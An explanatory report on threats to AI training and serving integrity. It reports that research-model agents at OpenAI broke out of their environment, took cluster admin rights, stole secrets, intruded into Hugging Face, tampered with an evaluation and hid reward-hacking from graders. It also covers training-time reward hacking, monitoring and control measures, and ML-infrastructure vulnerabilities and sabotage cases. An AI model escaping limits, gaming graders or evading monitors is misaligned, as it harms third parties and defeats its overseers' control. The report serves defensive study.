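From there the agents became administrators of a managed Kubernetes cluster, one that a cloud company hosts for its customer, and started a privileged pod with access to a machine's disk. They also read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. They used other credentials to set up public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

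OpenAI says the cluster supported its virtual machine environments, the isolated computers in which models carry out tasks during evaluation and some kinds of training. Neither of its August accounts mentions any change to weights, checkpoints or training code. The agents did alter a running evaluation, so scores from that environment could not be taken at face value. One agent replaced the programs that other agents used to connect to a live test container, and about half an hour later agents solved their assigned challenge.

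The sensor credentials are also a concern because investigators depend on monitoring data to find out what an intruder did, and this intruder held keys to part of the system that collects it. OpenAI reports no use of those keys to interfere with monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's identities at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents were reading the secrets by 14:43, controlled the underlying machine by 15:59 and had created a privileged pod by 16:35. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The alert came more than four hours before the agents used administrator rights over the cluster, and most of the damage happened while people were still working out what the alert meant.

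### What OpenAI rebuilt and shut down

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, the managed Kubernetes service, a database and the storage systems.

A rebuild on that scale is expensive, but it makes sense after an administrator-level compromise. Cleaning up removes only the changes that investigators have found. An intruder with administrator access can leave others in settings, images or stored credentials, and key material overlooked in the store's cache had just undone an earlier repair. Rebuilding avoids the need to find every change if the images and settings come from somewhere the intruder could not write to.

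OpenAI also withdrew the model that had driven most of the activity, an internal research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every job that used that family of models and had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI therefore needed most of a week to find all the running copies, even though it had every reason to search carefully.

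The agents had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and reached administrator-level access in one Kubernetes cluster. They also started a privileged pod in another cluster and copied four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials.

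### A model trained in a faulty environment

As far as the public record shows, nobody made an unauthorized change to the research model's weights, which OpenAI's own training program produced. The model's integrity was intact in Banerjee and Aarne's narrow sense of the word. But its training environment was not working as OpenAI intended, which may have affected its behavior more than a crude change to a checkpoint would have.

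OpenAI trained the model in May and June with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a model earns a high score by cheating and the grader does not detect it, training reinforces the cheating.

OpenAI found cases of this when it reviewed the training records. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent got hold of the hidden library, copied it into its answer and received a reward. Another task required a social media post to show a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its environment, changed the time and also received a reward. Some tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, for instance, an agent needed files from the internet, but its environment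 blocked access. OpenAI says it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way because training runs are so large and small faults in them are so common.

During part of one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data, rose sharply. The model was also being trained during the weeks when agents were using the package store as a message board and a way onto the internet. When its agents encountered a rebuilt store in July, they soon found a new way to leave messages there.

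This evidence supports a link between the training and the later behavior but doesn't show how strong it is. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". It searched the old records with monitoring tools that it had improved after learning what to look for, and it has not published a comparison with a similar model trained in a sound environment. The evaluation was also flawed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that hadn't learned to misbehave in training might still have done so when faced with a test they couldn't pass.

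File checks would not have revealed the problem, because every checkpoint could match its recorded hash and every image could be the approved one. The rising scores would have looked like progress. Restoring an older checkpoint would help only if it predated the problem, and the first unexpected file appeared in the store more than two months before anyone opened a security incident. The useful evidence was in the records of what the agents did to earn their rewards. Agents sometimes tried to alter their own outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI observed no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally relied on, so it could later reconstruct much of what happened.

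### The hardening plan

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By 23 October, OpenAI had described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it was resuming training with stronger defenses.

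The network measures are the best developed. Under the plan in OpenAI's August report, research clusters may connect only to a short list of approved destinations, and high-risk jobs get no internet access, either directly or through another service. Separate firewalls enforce these limits so that a compromised job cannot change them. The limits protect other companies from OpenAI's models and protect OpenAI's jobs from outside content, such as the false CyberGym image, which came from an account on an outside service. The October post goes further and describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which OpenAI tested by having its strongest models attack them.

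Other measures protect the machines and services that jobs share. High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host more strongly than a container does, and the surrounding cluster applies a second layer of network limits. If one layer fails, the other should keep an intruder away from the control plane. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the Artifactory credential that many jobs had shared. After 20 July, it removed Artifactory from this research environment. It plans to isolate, restrict or replace the remaining shared services.

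To protect the control plane, OpenAI is extending monitoring of accounts, networks and administrative actions to all its research environments. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Automated tests, run with OpenAI's own models, are meant to check that the barriers still hold after engineers make changes. This testing is sensible because a few unrelated changes to a cluster can remove a barrier that was secure a week earlier.

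OpenAI also wants to catch bad behavior before it turns into a security incident. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the company was monitoring every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had already tuned them to this kind of behavior.

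Responders to a severe alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, after which they are expected to pause the activity. Such a rule might have stopped the agents on 19 July before they read the secrets. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Nine days later it published safeguards that include a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction and an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 30-minute rule probably matters more than the 35-second limit, which applies only once someone gives the instruction.

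OpenAI is changing its training to keep models from learning bad behavior. It is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. Whether these changes work will depend on how often the graders miss a shortcut, because training will reinforce any they miss.

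The August plan covers containing models in much more detail than verifying the files that jobs receive. It does not mention fetching images by digest or requiring signatures on them. Removing Artifactory eliminated the store that the agents had compromised, but jobs still need packages and images, and jobs that fetch them by name depend on the replacement store to deliver the right files.

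## Experiment trackers, checkpoint files and serving software

Model weights are also files that one program stores and another fetches by name. On the way from the GPUs to users, they pass through an experiment tracker, cloud storage, a model registry and serving software. An intruder in any of these might change the model that users get without touching the training cluster. Attackers broke into several such programs in 2026 and, according to public accounts, sought credentials and computing power.

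### MLflow and the attacks of August 2026

MLflow, an open-source tracker and registry, has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. It keeps each run's settings and measurements in a database. Training programs can also send it files, including checkpoints, which it stores separately, often in a cloud service.

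MLflow's registry gives models names and version numbers. A team can attach a label such as "champion" to one version, and serving software that requests the champion gets whichever version has the label at that moment. The label works like a container tag, so someone with permission to move it can put a different model into service without altering any file. That person may also be able to edit the record of how a checkpoint was produced.

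CVE-2026-64849, the MLflow flaw that attackers used in August, is a server-side request forgery. It lets an outsider make the server send requests to internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach. On a rented cloud machine, one of those addresses belongs to the metadata service, which gives the machine temporary credentials for other cloud services. MLflow's default server accepted certain requests without a login and returned the internal service's reply to the sender. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw.

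According to Cyber Daily, the flaw became public on 2 August but had no CVE number until 17 August, and attacks began within hours of its getting one. Vulnerability scanners mostly look for numbered flaws, so a team that relied on a scanner may have received its first warning on the day the attacks started. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) the same day.

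WatchTowr, a company that monitors its clients' internet-facing systems, told SecurityWeek that attackers were reaching metadata services and taking cloud credentials and secrets. TheDropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials* (2026) notes that neither the US government nor MLflow's developers have identified victims, a campaign or an attacker. The public evidence supports the theft of credentials and secrets but includes no report of a changed model, and such a change would be hard to learn of without named victims.

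The stolen credentials may matter more than the flaw's official rating suggests. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. This rating covers only what the flaw allows by itself, and what a thief can do next depends on the permissions of the machine that runs MLflow. The MLflow server is commonly set up to transfer files to and from storage for its users, so it needs permission to read and write there. If a team keeps its checkpoints in the same place, a thief with those credentials could read them and perhaps replace them, and the storage service would treat the requests as authorized. Temporary credentials usually expire within hours, but an attacker can keep requesting new ones until the operator installs the fix.

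Another MLflow flaw involves storage more directly. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4035*, versions before 3.11.0 could send secrets from the server's settings, including credentials for cloud artifact storage, to an address that an attacker controlled. The attacker needed an ordinary account, or no account if the operator had left login off, which is MLflow's default.

MLflow's developers had also encountered the August problem before. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) records a request forgery flaw in the same feature in versions before 3.9.0, although exploiting that one required a login. The developers added a protection in version 3.10.0, but the August attackers bypassed it. Operators who turned on logins faced a different weakness. *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a built-in default password that gave remote attackers administrator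 rights. Operators can fix this by changing the password. Like Ray, MLflow seems to have been developed on networks where users trusted one another, and many teams now run it on networks where they can't.

### Checkpoints that can run code

PyTorch saves a checkpoint as an archive. Most of the archive consists of raw numbers, but a small part describes how to assemble them into layers. PyTorch writes that part with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. To rebuild an object, Python follows a list of instructions in the pickle file, and these instructions can call functions. This lets programmers save almost any object without writing special code for it, but it also lets whoever wrote the file decide what runs on the machine that opens it.

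Code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of the program that loads the file. In a training job, those permissions usually cover the data, the storage and the job's credentials. An intruder with access to only one pickle checkpoint may therefore end up controlling the whole job.

PyTorch's developers responded with a restricted loading mode called "weights_only", which permits only the functions and classes that ordinary weights need. According to PyTorch's documentation, it has been the default since version 2.6. Before that, programmers had to turn it on themselves.

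A flaw disclosed in April 2025 allowed an attacker's code to run even in the restricted mode, so developers who had followed PyTorch's advice to use that mode were still exposed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0, which also made the restricted mode the default. The researcher who reported the flaw noted in the advisory, listed by OSV as *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, that people chose the mode because PyTorch's own documentation had called it safe.

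GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second PyTorch flaw, published in January 2026, that let a specially made checkpoint corrupt memory in the restricted mode and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes it. CISA knew of no exploitation three days after publication, and on 21 October a statistical forecast gave a 0.8% chance of exploitation within 30 days. There is no public account of anyone using either flaw to break into a training cluster.

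The restricted mode is much safer than unrestricted loading. But it works by reading a list of instructions and blocking the dangerous ones, so any mistake in that filtering can let code run. Rule *B614* in Bandit, a tool that searches Python programs for security problems, recommends the mode as one of two safe ways to load a model, but its safety depends on the installed version of PyTorch. Teams are often reluctant to upgrade PyTorch during a long run because a new version can change numerical results, so a cluster may keep a known flaw for months.

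Bandit's other recommendation is safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file starts with a plain list of the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the numbers. The format has no way to give instructions or name a function, so the file's author cannot choose what the program reading it does, though that program could still contain an ordinary bug. Switching to safetensors does not always remove pickle from a cluster. A checkpoint for resuming training also holds things like the state of the random number generator, and many teams save those with PyTorch's usual method even if they publish the finished weights as safetensors. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user permits it.

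The safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code when it is loaded, but it doesn't verify where the weights came from. An intruder could replace the weights with others of the same shape, including ones that contain a backdoor, and the file would load without an error. To detect the replacement, a developer has to check a digital signature or compare the file's hash with one stored where the intruder could not change it.

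### Protecting stored checkpoints

A training job needs to write new checkpoints but not to change old ones, and storage systems do not always separate the two permissions. On an ordinary shared file system, a program that can write to a directory can usually replace the files already in it. In Amazon S3, which the *K2-Horizon* team used, permission to upload a file normally includes permission to upload another one under the same name.

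Versioning makes this kind of replacement reversible. The storage service keeps the old file as an earlier version and gives each version its own identifier and date. Training programs rarely rewrite finished checkpoints, so an investigator who finds a May version of a checkpoint from March has good reason to be suspicious. Versioning offers less protection against an administrator, who can permanently delete earlier versions or turn the feature off for future files.

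Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a period the operator chooses. Amazon's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, accounts with a special permission can remove the lock early. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the account owner. A developer who wants to be sure of having clean checkpoints after an administrator-level compromise, such as the one at OpenAI in July, would need compliance mode or an equivalent.

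The recovery tool still has to request the right version of the file. Object Lock preserves the old version but does not stop someone from uploading a new one under the same name, and a tool that requests the file by name alone gets the newest version. Requesting a specific version solves this, much as a digest does for container images. Object Lock also does not help if an intruder altered the weights before the training program saved them, because it would then preserve the altered copy.

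Storage cost is the main argument against locking everything. At two bytes per weight, the 375 billion weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model fill 750 gigabytes. A checkpoint that can resume training usually takes several times as much space, because it also holds running averages that guide later updates. The team deleted older checkpoints over time, which a long lock would prevent. Locking only one checkpoint in twenty, or one every 5,000 steps, would be cheaper. If an intruder tampered with the newest unlocked checkpoints, the developer might have to repeat up to 5,000 steps, not many more than the team lost in its longest rollback. If an intruder had been altering the run for weeks, the developer would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat far more steps.

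### Attacks on serving software

Once a developer approves a model, an inference engine such as vLLM loads the weights onto GPUs and computes the model's replies. Many companies add a gateway, a program that passes requests from their applications to one or more models and returns the replies. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 model providers. *Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it examines. A company that uses LiteLLM trusts it with its access keys for these providers, with every prompt and reply, and with the choice of which model answers.

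On 26 August Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three kinds of AI software: LiteLLM, the document search system RAGFlow and the workflow program Kestra. The attackers used different methods, but in each case they took credentials or set up a way to take them.

| Software | Theft | Mining | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models | Model providers' keys, passwords and database records | Yes | Added programs and login keys to keep access |
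| RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents | Installed code to copy new providers' keys | None seen | Changed the application's own files |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | Secrets from neighboring containers | Yes | Added a miner and a malicious workflow |

Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered LiteLLM through a gateway open to the internet. It points to two flaws that work together: CVE-2026-42271, which let a logged-in user run commands, and CVE-2026-48710, an error in a web library that could weaken the login check. For Kestra, it names CVE-2026-49869, which let an outsider bypass the login and submit a workflow. Microsoft could not determine which flaw, if any, let attackers run code in RAGFlow.

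The LiteLLM attackers read the database tables that hold the gateway's model settings and the keys it issues to its own users. Those settings connect each model name to a provider and address, so changing them could send users to a different model. Microsoft reports only that the attackers copied the records. Its evidence comes mainly from monitoring the programs, commands, files and network connections on the affected machines, which is good at catching a cryptocurrency miner or a command that copies a database, but probably less good at catching a single changed setting.

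RAGFlow is the only one of the three cases in which attackers rewrote part of the AI application itself. Their code loaded every time RAGFlow started, and it hid its own errors so that the application would keep working if the theft failed. Microsoft does not describe any change to the documents or answers, but the attackers had enough control to alter how the application behaved. They used that control to collect keys they could sell or use. Microsoft advises companies to guard AI gateways as carefully as their most sensitive password stores. Its recommendations include prompt updates, a login on every interface, no management pages on the public internet, and strict limits on outgoing connections.

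Many operators have not taken these steps. Of 3,074 LiteLLM servers that Wiz found on the public internet, 9.6%, or about 295, accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki also reports two flaws that Wiz found with the help of an AI coding tool. CVE-2026-59822 let outsiders get past the login for the part of LiteLLM that connects models to external tools, and CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run code with full control of the machine. LiteLLM's developers have fixed both. Another feature forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. Wiz showed that it could expose cloud credentials, but the developers declined to treat it as a flaw. As in the dispute over Ray, their view is that only trusted people will use the feature, which a server with a default key cannot ensure.

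CISA has listed CVE-2026-59822 as exploited, and Wiz saw attackers use it against decoy servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attacks on the decoys included credential theft, mining and prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that a model may mistake for instructions. Of the activity on these servers, only prompt injection was an attempt to change what a model does. Because decoys have no real users, these attempts show what attackers try but not how often they succeed.

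In October, attackers also reached LiteLLM's users through a malicious release. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how version 1.107.0 stole credentials with code that ran each time Python started. A login requirement would not have helped, because operators installed the malicious code themselves. The release could also load further code from elsewhere, so examining the package alone cannot establish everything that ran on a victim's machine.

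Other serving programs have had similar problems. Bifrost, a competing gateway, let anyone who could reach it run commands if the operator had disabled the management login. Version 2.1.0 fixes CVE-2026-90898, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). LMCache, which stores intermediate results so that engines such as vLLM need not process the same text twice, had an equally severe flaw and no fix in October. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-105192 affects servers listening on an address that other machines can reach, so operators can reduce the danger by keeping LMCache on a closed network.

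These flaws differ in how much access to a model they give an intruder. A company that buys access to a model through LiteLLM doesn't have the weights, so someone who breaks into its gateway doesn't get them either. An inference engine holds the weights in memory, so an intruder who can run code there may be able to read or change them. Engines can also be vulnerable through the libraries they use. Red Hat's entry in the GCVE record for the January PyTorch flaw lists a packaged copy of vLLM for Intel's Gaudi chips among the affected products. The version number of the repaired package looks like a timestamp from 29 May 2026, four months after PyTorch's developers disclosed the flaw. A team that had updated PyTorch on its training cluster could have still been serving its model with the older version during those four months.

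### A different model under the same name

Users know a model by its name and its answers. Someone could change those answers without altering the approved model file by moving a registry label, editing a gateway's settings or changing the text on its way to and from the model. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, lets administrators supply Python code, usually to block unsafe content, which it runs on the requests that pass through. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, could use that code to change what users read.

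Checking the software at startup does not guarantee that later responses come from the intended model. Some servers can produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running, and the software can add a hash of the weights. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attestation describes the machine only as it was at startup. An attacker who later gets code running inside the protected part of the machine could replace the weights in memory or send requests to another model, and the original attestation would still look correct. Earlier research cited in the paper found ways to influence which of several models is chosen without changing the models or the code.

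EVOLVE monitors the program while it answers a request. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory passes through a small monitor. If code that does not belong to the requested model tries to change the answer, the monitor marks the result as invalid. The hardware then signs that mark together with the input and the answer, and the user can check all three. In tests, requests took on average 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The tests show that the idea works, but the slowdown for large language models is still unknown. Those models are far larger and do most of their work on GPUs, whereas EVOLVE protects a virtual machine on an Intel processor.

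Chantasantitam and colleagues also consider a customer who suspects that a provider has sent a request to a smaller, less capable model. Providers have a reason to do this because smaller models cost less to run. The effect on the customer is much the same as that of a break-in, but the provider's security team would find no breach, because the provider authorized the change.

Replacing a served model does less lasting damage than tampering with a training run, because a developer who discovers the replacement can reload the approved file, whereas every checkpoint saved after an altered one builds on it. Finding out who received answers from the wrong model is harder. The developer needs a record of which weights each server had loaded at a given time, kept outside the registry or gateway that the intruder controlled.

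## Insider sabotage and ordinary faults

Most of the intruders described so far had to gain access first, but someone who trains models for a living already has an account, can change code, and knows which changes colleagues would question. The best-known public allegation of deliberate interference with training concerns an insider, an intern at ByteDance.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, anonymous posters on Chinese social media said an intern had planted code in ByteDance's training systems. They put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Rogelberg's (2024) Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. Some said the intern had sat in meetings about the faults while "pretending to be clueless." Fortune's headline states the $10 million figure as fact, but the article attributes it to the posts.

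On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training jobs of a research project in its commercial technology team, and said it had informed the intern's university. It called the rumored losses and the figure of 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large models. 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026) recounts an internal notice of 5 November that dated the interference to June and July 2024 and attributed it to the intern's dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources.

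ByteDance then sued in Beijing's Haidian district. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that the defendant was Tian Keyu and that the company wanted 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), an unusual sum to seek from an intern. It also wanted 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode, ByteDance went to court because Tian had repeatedly denied involvement.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Accounts differ on whether Tian also lost his pay. Bloomberg saw a ruling that also made him forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000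 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs. The ruling doesn't settle how much damage he did, since a court can reject a damages claim because the loss is hard to prove.

Tian no longer denies interfering. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He therefore used a chatbot to help him write a program that made the other intern's jobs stall or stop, which he conceded was wrong. Former colleagues replied with a document that describes much more extensive interference.

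| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days | About four months |
| Target | A research project's training jobs | One intern's jobs, about five times | Two projects in turn, the second a major video model called Goku |
| Effect | Wasted resources, but no harm to commercial projects or large models | None on other members' research | Months of debugging, including by infrastructure staff |

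Three people signed the colleagues' document. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. This is good evidence that the document is genuine but weaker evidence for each claim in it, because the signatories' own work suffered and outsiders cannot inspect the internal records they cite. Tian has an obvious reason to play down the episode, and in 2024 he denied it altogether. ByteDance's account of two months of interference is also hard to reconcile with the ten days he describes.

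The colleagues separately allege that Tian misled them about an image model his own project was training on about a thousand GPUs. They say the model he gave the team to try was really PixArt, which anyone can download, and that he altered the requests it received so that comparing the two would not reveal the substitution. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared. If the accusation is true, colleagues were judging months of work by the output of somebody else's model. Comparing the weights on the server with the project's latest checkpoint would have revealed the difference.

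The conduct Tian admits sabotaged a colleague's work, and the main harm was lost time. Nobody in this dispute alleges a backdoor or any other attempt to make a model serve an outsider.

### Why the team did not suspect a person

According to the colleagues, the first target was LlamaGen, a research project led by interns that used no more than 100 GPUs. ByteDance began to put more resources into video generation in April 2024, and the interference moved to Goku. From May to July, Goku's training kept going wrong. The team read logs, reran jobs and tried to reproduce the problems on other machines. The faults were intermittent, so when training recovered after a change, nobody could tell whether the change had fixed anything.

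When a few of the hundreds of machines in a large training job malfunction, engineers have many innocent explanations to check, such as a chip, a batch of data, a setting or a bug. The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the debugging discussions, where he could have influenced which explanations the team pursued.

According to the document, the team found the cause by accident on 30 July, when someone investigating a faulty job noticed altered code on one machine, in the part of PyTorch that feeds data to the training program. Tian was the only person besides the machine's owner listed in the login records. The next day the team found more files in his personal directory that it believed he had written to disrupt training.

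Large clusters fail often, which may explain why this went unnoticed for four months. Figures from ByteDance's ByteRobust system imply about 55,000 incidents in three months, nearly 46,000 of which were not deliberate stops by engineers. One job on 1,000 GPUs began a new run roughly every nine hours.

An engineer who assumes that the next failure is an ordinary fault will therefore almost always be right. Treating every failure as possible sabotage would be impractical, and it would create distrust in a team whose members routinely change shared code. A saboteur benefits from this assumption even without trying to hide, as long as the damage resembles the failures that engineers expect.

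### Silent data corruption

Some faults leave no error message to investigate. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running, and the training program uses that number to update the weights.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines how such chips affect a model. It compares the same training on a healthy machine and on machines with this defect, tracking the training loss, the size of the gradients and the distance between the resulting weights. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, the loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart.

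The defective machines differed in how often they made errors and how bad the errors were, yet the weights drifted at a similar rate on most of them. The paper attributes the drift mainly to the training process. A tiny change in the weights alters the next gradient, which alters the weights again, so even a rare error sends the run along a different path, though usually to a model of similar quality.

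A second experiment tested this by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower task. Most defective machines produced models that were clearly better than the starting model and about as good as those from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's models no more than if the training data had been shuffled into a different order. However, on CosmosQA, a set of reading comprehension questions, the loss curves from some defective machines diverged from the healthy machine's.

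In these results, the loss stayed normal on machines that were producing errors, so a normal loss curve does not prove that every calculation was correct. Investigators also can't treat different weights as proof of tampering, because a faulty chip or a different shuffle of the data is enough to produce them.

The damage can be worse than drift. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that a fault in one place can cause brief jumps in the loss, a lasting change in the weights, or invalid values that spread through the calculation. They built a lightweight detector that flags suspicious updates and has the program repeat the latest step. The method worked well on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has nearly 300 times as many weights as the largest of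 them, so these tests are weak evidence of the method's overhead or reliability at that scale.

*TrainSDC* (2026) tested how many faults a detector misses by deliberately corrupting numbers during the training of two small models, 1,209 times in each. The detector caught 71% of the faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B. Small faults were the hardest to catch. When only ten numbers were wrong, the detector caught 43% and 41% of the faults, compared with 86% and 78% when 100,000 were wrong.

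There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate a run of 100,000 steps would have about 60. Repeating 60 steps would barely lengthen the run, so a large developer could probably tolerate the extra false alarms from a more sensitive setting.

Whether the detector caught a fault depended on the fault's location as well as its size. The detector recomputes one part of the attention calculation, the operation that relates each token to others in the text, and it caught every error placed directly in that part. Across both models it missed 797 faults, of which 135 were in another part of the attention calculation. It missed as many large errors there as small ones, and making the errors ten thousand times more numerous did not make them easier to detect, because the detector does not recompute that part.

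### Checks that catch both, and where they differ

A check can catch both faults and sabotage if it compares a result with what it should have been. Monitoring the loss and gradients is a crude way to do this, but it will detect a large disturbance from either source. Repeating a step is more precise, provided the repetition is independent of whatever went wrong. It can expose an occasional chip error because the chip will probably give the right answer the second time. But an altered program will give the same wrong answer twice, so the comparison will miss it unless the second attempt uses a clean copy of the software, preferably on another machine.

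A fault that stays with one machine reasonably suggests a hardware problem, but altered software can produce the same pattern. In the ByteDance colleagues' account, the altered code was in a single machine's software environment, so the fault it caused could have looked just like a bad chip. Replacing the machine would have stopped the symptoms but might also have destroyed the evidence. Comparing the installed files with their originals before discarding a suspect machine would avoid this, and would also catch files damaged by a failing disk.

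Hardware tests and access records help distinguish sabotage from ordinary faults. A chip that repeatedly fails a standard calculation is probably defective. Login records and files saved in someone's directory point to a person, as evidence of this kind did in the ByteDance case. Such records are much less useful when colleagues share an account or when the suspect can edit them.

Deliberate interference can also affect a model differently from random error. A faulty chip's errors are random, so they push the weights mostly in directions that don't matter, and later training can absorb them. Someone who controls the data or the gradients can choose a direction and repeatedly push the weights that way in steps too small to stand out. The finding that models from defective machines were about as good as the others is therefore much less reassuring about deliberate tampering than about hardware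 faults.

The detection rates in *TrainSDC* have the same limitation. They are averages over faults that the researchers spread across the model, whereas a saboteur who knows what the detector covers might target the places where it is weak. A saboteur can also stop during an investigation and resume afterward, while a defective chip will usually keep failing as engineers test it. The published rates therefore don't measure the chance of catching a deliberate attack. A detector designed for hardware faults is still worth running, because it catches careless sabotage and helps clear up many of the innocent failures that would otherwise hide sabotage.

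### Who would have a motive

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system. States have large budgets, skilled teams and secret knowledge of software flaws. The main precedents for such attacks by states are Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear program, and Triton, which targeted safety equipment in industrial plants. A state might want to weaken a rival's AI industry or plant a backdoor in a military system. States are restrained by the risk of diplomatic damage and retaliation if the victim identifies them, and by a reluctance to use up secret flaws on minor targets.

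These precedents show willingness and skill, but neither was an attack on a training run. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to attempt sabotage while AI is not yet central to weapons development and the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build much more capable systems. They think AI could plausibly become central to weapons development in the near future, and would expect states to attempt sabotage if it did. Subversion may attract states sooner, because a model that many government offices use could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even without such a race.

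Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. An insider might be working for a foreign government, acting on an ideology or nursing a grievance. The law deters some insiders, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no test of whether US computer crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Executives would also gain the most from a powerful model secretly loyal to them. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention.

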